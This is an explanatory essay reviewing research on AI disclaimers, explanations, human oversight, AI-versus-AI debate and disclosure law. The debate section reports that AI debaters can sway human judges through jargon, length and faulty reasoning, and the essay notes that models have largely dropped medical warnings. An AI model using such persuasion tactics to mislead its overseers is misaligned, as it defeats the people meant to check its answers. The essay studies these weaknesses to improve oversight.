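Warnings can't help users if AI models leave them out. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to AI models released between 2022 and 2025. Only about 1% of the 2025 outputs included a statement that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. The study counted only what the models wrote, not fixed warnings at the bottom of the screen, which may be the only ones a user gets.

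Asking people whether a warning influenced them is a poor way to find out whether it did. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study of 52 people, Todkar (2026) varied the position of a disclaimer and found no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. They rated the influence of a banner at 3.26 out of 5, and when there was no disclaimer, they still rated its influence at 3.12. Each person judged about ten texts, so some may have been thinking of a disclaimer on an earlier text.

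### The standard warning

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). When the researchers asked people to highlight what they liked or found helpful in sample notices, people favoured reminders to verify the results over statements that AI can be wrong. Many also wanted to know how to verify the results. One wrote, "Suggestions on how to do that quickly and easily would be helpful."

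Of those who answered a question about checking AI results, about three quarters said they did so at least sometimes. About one in nine said they checked when a result looked suspicious, but a wrong dose usually looks the same as a correct one.

Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council's research institute, advise developers to give clear advice on how to check AI output instead of vague, repeated warnings, which seems sensible. They also advise developers to mention that AI is improving, because people liked phrases such as "constantly improving". The survey did not test whether people who read such phrases check more, and they may plausibly check less.

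*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's real warning in a randomised trial. In the trial, 186 medical students diagnosed three written cases, then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for a different diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

The paper's title slightly overstates this result. The students seldom took the advice anyway, so the warning could do little to make them more cautious. The data are also compatible with the warning halving the odds that students changed their minds or more than doubling them. Because the researchers had made every case ambiguous, the trial can't show whether students who changed their minds were wrong to do so.

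A different experiment found some benefit. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. One group saw a fixed disclaimer under all the advice, reminding them to verify it. Another saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model's confidence was low, and another got advice that implied the answer without stating it.

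The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 66% | 44% |
| With a fixed disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice. It did not do so on the task with the jars, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so nobody could do what the disclaimer recommended. If the disclaimer helped, it was probably by making people think again.

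### When people distrust everything

The highlighting in the same experiment shows how a warning can do harm. People rejected more of the wrong advice, but they seem to have rejected more of the right advice too. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the AI is right. If half its advice is right, people make the correct choice about whether to follow it 55% of the time without highlighting and 57% with it:

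0.5 × 66% + 0.5 × 44% = 55%

0.5 × 52% + 0.5 × 62% = 57%

If 90% of the advice is right, the same rates give about 64% without highlighting and 53% with it. People's lower acceptance of right advice could be due to chance, and they might react differently to a better adviser. But the arithmetic applies to any warning that makes people more suspicious of all advice. Such a warning could lead a user to ignore correct advice to go to hospital, or a caseworker to send back every recommendation and delay claims that were ready to be paid.

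### What more information about the risks achieved

Standard disclaimers are very short, so longer and more specific ones might work better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 500 US adults. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

One group of 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards. Each card described one risk, with an example conversation about health and an explanation of what was wrong with the AI's reply. In one example, someone says they are planning a family with their partner, and the AI assumes the partner is a husband.

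The cards came in four versions. They described risks from either a general list or a list about health, and some people also got cards on how language models work, explaining, for example, that they generate probable text. All 500 people then watched the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

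| Comparison | Difference in trust | Difference in confidence about when to rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards or standard disclaimer | −0.45 | −0.14, not significant |
| Health risks or general risks | −0.26 | +0.06, not significant |
| With or without an account of how models work | −0.21, not significant | −0.06, not significant |

The differences are in standard deviations. A fall of 0.45 means that about two thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted AI more than the typical person who saw the cards. On the five-point scale, average trust was 2.73 with the cards and 3.13 without. People's confidence about when to rely on AI averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would increase it.

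The health cards lowered trust more than the general cards did, even though both used health examples. The researchers attribute this to relevance, but the two sets of cards listed different risks, so the health cards may simply have been more worrying. The result for explaining how models work was borderline, with p = 0.071 in one test and a value just under the usual 0.05 threshold in another. Any effect is probably small.

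Part of the fall in trust may come from the procedure, because people who had just rated the importance of a series of risks could easily have guessed that the researchers expected them to trust AI less. But trust fell more for some uses than for others. AI became less attractive than before, relative to a web search, for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. People preferred AI for companionship whether or not they had seen the cards.

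The effects also depended on how much people already knew, which the researchers measured with two questions about language models. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people with the least knowledge trusted AI most and were most confident about when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust most among people with little knowledge, but raised confidence only among those with more knowledge. They lowered confidence among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

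These results come from 15 exploratory analyses that the researchers planned. A strict correction for that number requires a p-value below about 0.003. The link between knowledge and confidence is below that threshold (p = 0.001), but the other two results aren't.

The experiment measured only how confident people were in their decisions, not how accurate those decisions were. Participants did not have to pick out the answers that needed checking. The researchers had hoped confidence would rise, but if the people who knew least were also overconfident, a fall in their confidence would be an improvement. Bo and colleagues, who compared confidence with accuracy, found that on their logic questions people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the AI's advice than after a right one.

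The written comments suggest that the cards lacked specific guidance. Many people concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. One wrote, "It feel like AI can not be trusted." Another took an example about privacy as evidence that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

### Labels that identify AI as the author

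Some labels identify a text as AI-written but don't mention errors. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about the author.

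The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval of −1.73 to 1.96, so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the persuasive effect. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they had noticed it and completed the first four steps, but the messages still persuaded them.

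It may have been reasonable for readers to judge the AI-labelled messages on their merits and not discount them, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors and the label described the AI as an expert. The experiment took place in July 2024, and attitudes to AI have changed since then. Even at the time, older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

The result is more troubling if it also holds for false messages, and some evidence suggests it might. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which information about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

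### Marking the doubtful parts

A warning that appears under every answer can't help the user decide which answers to check. Developers could instead have the AI express doubt only where it is uncertain. The phrasing seems to matter. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Readers may also take "I'm not sure" to mean very different chances of error, just as they interpret "very unlikely" differently.

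Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), who summarise that result in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed signals. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on doubtful words.

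None of these signals improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The shaded words had the opposite effect to a warning. People who saw them agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without any signal. They agreed more with both its right and wrong answers, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe.

The diagram discouraged people from checking. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a signal, and made fewer web searches. One person explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information". People may have felt that the diagram made checking unnecessary, although its scores came from the same model as the answers. Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a user who searches only when the score is bad will miss those errors.

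Describing where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a medical chatbot might carry the warning "This assistant sometimes gives the adult dose when you ask about a child," so a parent would know to check the dose. But the developer must have tested the system well enough to know its weak points and be willing to publish them.

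### A browser warning that people obeyed

Security engineers have studied warnings on a larger scale than AI researchers have. A web browser normally uses a system called SSL to encrypt the connection to a site and confirm the site's identity. If this fails, an attacker on the same network might be able to read the user's email or bank statements, so the browser shows a warning and lets the user turn back or continue.

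In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote the Google Chrome browser's warning, following the usual advice on plain language. They replaced a title about an untrusted "security certificate" with "Your connection is not private". The text below the title said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The text's reading grade fell from 11.0 to 6.6.

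The team then tested the wording with short online surveys. In one question, people chose whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email or the computer getting malware. With the old wording, 37.7% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 49.2% with the new wording. Guessing would give 50%, so the old wording had misled people and the new wording left them doing no better than chance.

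Another question was about what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either wording, only 18% correctly chose bank statements. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including the documents on their own computer.

But Felt's team had also changed the design. They made the button for turning back bright blue and put the link for continuing behind another link labelled "Advanced". In a field experiment with users of test versions of Chrome, they could separate the effects of wording and design:

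| Wording | Design | People who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | 58.3% |

Plainer wording in Chrome's warning raised the share of users who turned back by 1.2 percentage points, and the new design added another 26. Plain language had little chance to help because users decided within about two seconds in half of cases. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

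### When it is acceptable to guide people without informing them

Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the warning, and regarded obedience as a fallback if they couldn't achieve that. The fallback suited this case because turning back was usually a minor inconvenience, continuing could expose the user's bank account, and the engineers knew much more about the threat than most users did. Users could still continue if they had a good reason.

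It also had drawbacks. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, and some of the extra people who turned back were avoiding harmless sites. People who obey a warning without understanding it are also unprepared for cases the designer didn't foresee. In an earlier study of browser warnings, one person thought they were safe because they used a Mac. That reasoning might make sense for a virus, but using a Mac doesn't stop someone from intercepting the connection.

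The same approach could work for the chatbot user. A prominent button beside any answer about a dose could open the official leaflet for that medicine. The user wouldn't need to know why language models generate false numbers, because checking a dose is nearly always worth a few seconds. But the developer has less incentive to add that button than Google had to fix its browser warning, because the button sends people away from the product.

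Designers can reasonably steer overseers towards evidence without explaining every reason, but they shouldn't steer them towards a conclusion. Software that makes a caseworker open the claimant's file before deciding is easy to defend, because looking at the evidence is part of the job. It is harder to defend a bright blue "Approve" button, because the caseworker is there to make a judgment that the software's designer can't make in advance. Similarly, an interface can direct a legislator's aide to the limitations of a safety test, but there is no safe default for how the member should vote.

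### The hundredth warning

People stop paying attention to frequent signals that seldom matter, which psychologists call habituation. Browser warnings have partly avoided this because they are rare. Most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, which may be why the redesign kept its effect. In *Alice in Warningland*, a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that people continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fake sites, and a quarter of Chrome's.

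Many SSL warnings are false alarms, which makes them harder to take seriously. In *Improving SSL warnings*, a set of slides on the same project, Felt lists causes such as a computer clock set to the wrong time or a Wi-Fi network's login page, and asks how browsers can "stop crying wolf". Her first goal for a good warning was that it appear only during an attack.

A chatbot's standing disclaimer appears with every answer, right or wrong, so someone who asks a hundred questions sees it a hundred times. Experiments with disclaimers mostly tested the first few encounters. People in the study by Bo and colleagues answered four questions, and the researchers doubted that the disclaimer's benefit would last. Kelley and colleagues suggest that new users may need reminders more often than experienced ones.

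Ignoring the disclaimer can be a sensible response to experience. If an assistant gets 1% of answers wrong, someone who checks twenty answers has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of finding no mistake, and would naturally conclude that checking is a waste of time. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and varied how often it failed. People used it less when they saw more errors. As AI systems improve, users will see fewer errors and have less reason to stay alert for the ones that remain.

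Showing warnings only where errors are most likely would help users catch them. Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 6 of those errors are among its 100 answers about doses. Nobody will check all 1,000 answers because each one carries a warning, but if only the dose answers carry one, a user would have 100 to check and could catch six of the ten errors. Users might then assume that answers without a warning are safe, and become more likely to accept the other four errors. To test whether selective warnings work, developers should therefore include some wrong answers without warnings and count how many people still catch them.

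## Does better understanding lead to better oversight?

People who understand an AI system better don't reliably catch more of its errors. In the best-known experiments, people who could see how a system worked predicted its output more accurately but were often worse at correcting its large mistakes. Across many studies, people given explanations along with AI advice have made only slightly more accurate decisions than people given the advice alone. Alerts about unusual cases, feedback on earlier decisions and a second AI system that argues the opposite side look more promising, though the evidence for each is limited.

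### An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people will notice a system's mistakes if they can see how it works (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018; final version 2021). Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's estimates.

In the first experiment, one group had no model. The other four groups all got the same estimates for ordinary apartments, but they differed in whether the model's formula used two facts about each apartment or eight, and in whether people could see the formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount.

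People who saw this simple formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people given the eight-fact version with a hidden formula, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate on average.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, an odd combination that the formula didn't account for, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. People who weren't given an estimate gave lower, more sensible prices than those who were.

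| Experiment | People | What was new | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the large mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US norm | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People guessed every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw an alert about the odd layout | Yes without the alert, no significant difference with it |

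The researchers' main explanation is that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange apartment. The procedure in the first two experiments may be another reason, because people had to predict the model's estimate just before giving their own. Those who could see the formula predicted a very high price, which may have influenced their own estimates. Those who couldn't see it wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout and predicted a lower price, so their misunderstanding may have helped them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers dropped the prediction step from the fourth experiment and people who saw the formula still did worse.

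The alert, written in red, pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A benefits office could write something similar: "This claimant moved three times in a year, which is rare in the data used to build this system." This would draw the caseworker's attention to the case instead of explaining the system.

It is hard to know which cases need an alert. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew because they had studied the formula and realised that it would overprice extra bathrooms. Understanding the model helped these specialists find its errors when they had time to look for them in advance, but it didn't help people who were pricing one apartment after another.

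### Accepting more advice, right or wrong

Later experiments suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept AI advice without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of correct AI advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. Appropriate reliance on the AI rose by two to four percentage points overall. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

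A system that is nearly always right becomes more useful if people follow it more often, but an overseer is there mainly to catch the system's mistakes.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who scored higher on a test of how the system used its inputs made better decisions and relied on the system more. But people who were given explanations also accepted more wrong advice, which was partly explained by their trust in the system and their feeling that they understood it.

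Subject expertise isn't necessarily enough for good oversight. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves were harmful.

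Longer explanations are unlikely to help either. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which they made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

Explanations seem more useful when they make the AI's advice easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. It also describes a study in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while links to sources encouraged them to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones.

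Suppose a system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant's income statements don't match. It could just explain this in a clear sentence, or it could also show the two statements side by side with the conflicting figures marked. The caseworker might then see within seconds that one figure is weekly and the other monthly, without learning anything about AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. The experiments with apartments suggest that the first kind deserves more attention than discussions of transparency usually give it.

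### The average effect of an explanation

The results of a single experiment can depend heavily on its task, so meta-analyses give a better idea of what to expect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, with no help, with AI advice, or with AI advice and an explanation. The differences below are in standard deviations.

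| Comparison | Difference in performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice and explanation, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same comparison, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means the typical person with an explanation did better than about 54% of people who had only the advice. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed important factors, gave a counterfactual or showed similar cases.

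These averages count all correct decisions, so they are a limited measure of oversight. If an explanation led people to accept more right advice and more wrong advice, the average could stay almost the same even though people caught fewer errors.

A larger meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed its 74 studies. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but the result seemed to depend on whether people learned the correct answer after each decision.

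In studies that gave explanations without this feedback, the human-AI combination scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the human or AI alone (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above (interval −0.18 to 0.48). These figures compare the combination with the better performer alone, not with people who had no explanation, so the first doesn't mean that explanations lowered performance by 0.31.

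Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. That is plausible, but only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned who received it. The studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the results held when the researchers adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time.

Feedback also teaches people mainly about the kinds of error they encounter. In the first apartment experiment, everyone practised on ten apartments and saw the real prices, but the researchers kept the oddest layouts for the end. The practice did not prepare people for these layouts, such as an apartment with a third bathroom.

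### Professionals with biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases. They were therefore not approving recommendations automatically, but they were no more likely to overrule the biased system than the fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

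This experiment compared fair and biased advice, so it can't show whether a better explanation would have helped. There is reason to doubt that it would. Suppose a system recommends 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. Of the 60 women it refuses, 40 would also have been refused as men, and the other 20 are refused because they are women. A recruiter looking at one refused woman can't tell which group she is in, however well the recruiter understands the explanation. A monthly table of recommendations by sex would reveal the pattern, but somebody has to collect the figures and have the authority to act on them.

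Overseers' motives also affect oversight. In interviews after the experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI. Employers have to decide what that guidance should be before clearer wording can help convey it.

### Two AI systems that disagree

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and the overseer chooses between them, instead of relying on a better explanation from one system. Researchers proposed this in 2018 for supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. They hoped that a true answer would be easier to defend than a false one, because each side would expose the other's mistakes.

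Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. The table shows the share of correct answers in three of these experiments.

| Study | Questions | One AI adviser | Two opposing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A story the person could not read | 78%, compared with 60% unaided | 88%, compared with 60% unaided |
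| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

The best results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Participants answered questions about a science-fiction story that the AI systems had read but they had not. The systems could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. This safeguard mattered because a system defending a wrong answer could otherwise have invented a plot in which it was right. The researchers also trained their 30 participants and kept the 21 who did best on measures such as the quality of their reasoning, so ordinary readers might do worse.

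Being able to question the two systems during the debate made no difference to accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for a legislator's aide who has only a transcript.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making the systems more persuasive, using other AI models as judges. The judges became more accurate when opposing systems were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. An overview in *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes the decline to judges agreeing more often with stronger advisers. If people respond the same way, fluent explanations from a single system could become more dangerous as the system improves.

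People's prior beliefs can also interfere with their judgement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared AI debate with a single AI adviser, recruiting 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one. In those cases, people abandoned the right answer about half the time. With debate, both groups improved by about seven points. The sceptics also improved by five points with a single adviser, and their final scores did not differ significantly between the two methods.

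In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the larger rise in accuracy of the two studies that measured people before and after. But the debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be a return towards chance. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 68% around the final score. Debate may have corrected people's misconceptions without making their judgments much more accurate than guessing.

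Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and reached 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A committee that hears two experts disagree could therefore have its members write down their views before they talk.

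People's confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy here than in the studies of contracts and privacy notices. When people in the story experiment were at least 75% confident in an answer, they were right 94% of the time. Perhaps hearing a good argument for the other side gives people a better sense of how much they don't know.

A weakness of debate is that people can respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty reasoning or an early framing that its later arguments kept returning to. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

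Jargon alone moved verdicts by about seven points, but each tactic had too few readers for the result to be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues discarded manipulated debates that swayed none of six AI models, so the average effect probably overstates what such tactics would achieve if a debater used them at random. Plain-language rules for both sides might reduce the problem, but the researchers did not test any.

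### The case against mandated disclosure

So far, the overseer has read what was on the screen. But Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, another US law professor, argue in their book that disclosure laws usually fail because people don't use the information. Lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, and each looks cheap and sensible, but readers face all of them together and can't read more than a fraction. Even someone who reads one carefully may lack the background to apply it, since a figure for a loan or a treatment means little without knowing what the alternatives are like. It is therefore reasonable for people to save time by ignoring most disclosures.

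Plain language makes each document easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the number of documents. The 22 AI cards and related material that Campsie and colleagues collected would take 33 hours to read. If developers halved the length of everything, an aide would still need two full working days to read it, and the next release might be a month away. Shorter cards also wouldn't give the aide the background to judge whether a test was good.

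*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three further problems in rules about AI training data. One is that the required information often doesn't serve the stated purpose. California requires developers to publish a summary that includes whether their training data contains personal information. People who want to know whether a developer used their data would need a way to search the training data, and no current policy requires developers to provide one.

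Enforcement is another problem. Supporters of AI disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that US regulators rarely check them. When the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Clearer labels would not have made those errors easier to detect.

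Even when readers understand a disclosure, it may not change what anyone does. A developer can accurately describe unrepresentative data and keep using it. It can also train a fair model on flawed data or an unfair one on good data, so a reader who understands the data summary may still misjudge the product.

### Readers who work for other readers

One reply is that disclosures were never meant only for ordinary people. A journalist, auditor or regulator can read a technical disclosure and pass on what matters, so it may be useful even if very few citizens read it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should decide who each report is for and which decision it should inform. They list investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers as audiences, and note that benchmark scores may be useful to researchers but probably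 mean little to policymakers. Allison-Hope and Wallace both work with companies on disclosure, and Wallace's employer, the Partnership on AI, publishes recommendations on it, so they have an interest in disclosure succeeding.

AI already has such intermediaries. Simula's researchers found the safety declines in Mythos 5 by comparing system cards, which very few legislators would have done. Competitors can also challenge each other's claims. Shen and colleagues cite POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company that sued Coca-Cola over claims about using pomegranate juice in a drink. Regulators were investigating POM's own health claims at the time. A jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

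This reply implies that a good disclosure should include details that intermediaries can check, even those a plain-language editor would cut. Intermediaries also need enough money and independence to publish bad news, and the record on nutrition labels shows what happens when nobody has the resources to check them. They must still explain what they find to lay overseers, who may misread "low risk" as easily in an auditor's report as in a developer's.

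Another reply is that most mandated disclosures were never tested on readers, so they are poor evidence of how well good disclosures can work. The drug facts box, which its designers did test, more than doubled the share of people who chose the better heartburn drug. Shen and colleagues also cite a review by Fung and colleagues of 18 disclosure policies, which found many ineffective or counterproductive but concluded that disclosure can work when designed around its users.

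This is a good objection to the claim that disclosure must fail. It doesn't show that every well-written notice works, because Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested the recommended formats and found almost no effect on people who had no reason to read them. The people choosing a heartburn drug, by contrast, had a decision to make and a table that bore directly on it. A legislator's aide is in that position only if the card contains something that could change a vote, a question or a clause.

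### A better text, training or an adviser

No study appears to have compared these three remedies for lay overseers of AI. The indirect evidence suggests that they solve different problems.

| Remedy | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better text | An alert about an odd case led people to correct the model more | Somebody must know in advance what to point out |
| Training with feedback | Studies with feedback and explanations had better results than studies with explanations alone | No study assigned feedback at random, and rare errors may never come up |
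| Independent expert adviser | Opposing AI arguments improved accuracy in three studies | The advisers in these three studies were AI systems, not people, and the overseer must be able to trust an adviser |

The poor results for single AI advisers don't show that expert advice is useless, because the researchers told those systems which answer to defend, and it was wrong half the time. An honest specialist would try to be right. The danger is that the overseer won't know which kind of adviser they have. Suppose a developer makes 100 safety claims, of which 20 lack good evidence. An adviser who questions 15 of the weak claims and 5 of the sound ones gives the overseer 20 objections to pursue, three quarters of them justified. An adviser who depends on the developer for work might question none, and the overseer couldn't tell whether the claims were all sound or the adviser had held back.

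For the caseworker, training looks most useful, because benefit decisions are frequent and some have answers the office can establish. A manager could mix in old claims whose correct outcome is known, including unusual ones the system got wrong, and give the answer right after each decision. Asking for the caseworker's own view before showing the recommendation would take little extra effort. In the apartment experiment that asked people for their own view first, seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake, although that experiment differed from the others in other ways too.

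This kind of training won't work for an aide who reads system cards. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from late or unclear feedback, and an aide may never find out whether a developer was right to call a risk low. An adviser is a better choice, ideally with a second adviser who argues against the first. Both should cite page numbers for their claims. The aide may not be able to settle a dispute about test methods, but they can check whether a sentence an adviser quotes is in the card.

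## Does the law require disclosures to be understood, and how could that be tested?

Most rules on AI disclosures cover what a company must write and where readers must be able to find it. Some EU rules also aim at the reader's understanding, but they don't require anyone to measure it. EU medicines law does, by requiring drug companies to test their leaflets on patients. An AI developer could test a page of a system card in a similar way, although comparing two versions takes far more readers than testing a leaflet.

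### Wording or understanding?

The table separates rules about the text from rules about the reader. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a benefits office.

| Rule | Requirement | What it governs | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that deployers can understand | Wording and content | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits | Understanding, without a test | December 2027 or August 2028 |
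| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A clear notice that people are dealing with AI | Wording and placement | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful" explanations of decisions | Wording and content | August 2026, but see below |
| EU data protection law | Explanations that let people understand and challenge automated decisions | Understanding, without a test | Already applies |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and reports | Placement, content and truth | January 2026 |
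| California's privacy regulations | A plain-language notice before certain automated decisions | Wording | January 2027 |
| EU medicines law | Leaflets that companies have tried out on patients | Understanding, with a test | 2005 |

Articles 13 and 14 cover high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and public services. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current legal text, which requires the instructions for such a system to be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". A manual could arguably meet this requirement if a benefits office's technical staff understand it, even if no caseworker can.

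Article 14 is closer to what a caseworker needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. But the supplier only has to make this understanding possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could probably comply by providing good information and training materials, even if a caseworker learned nothing from them.

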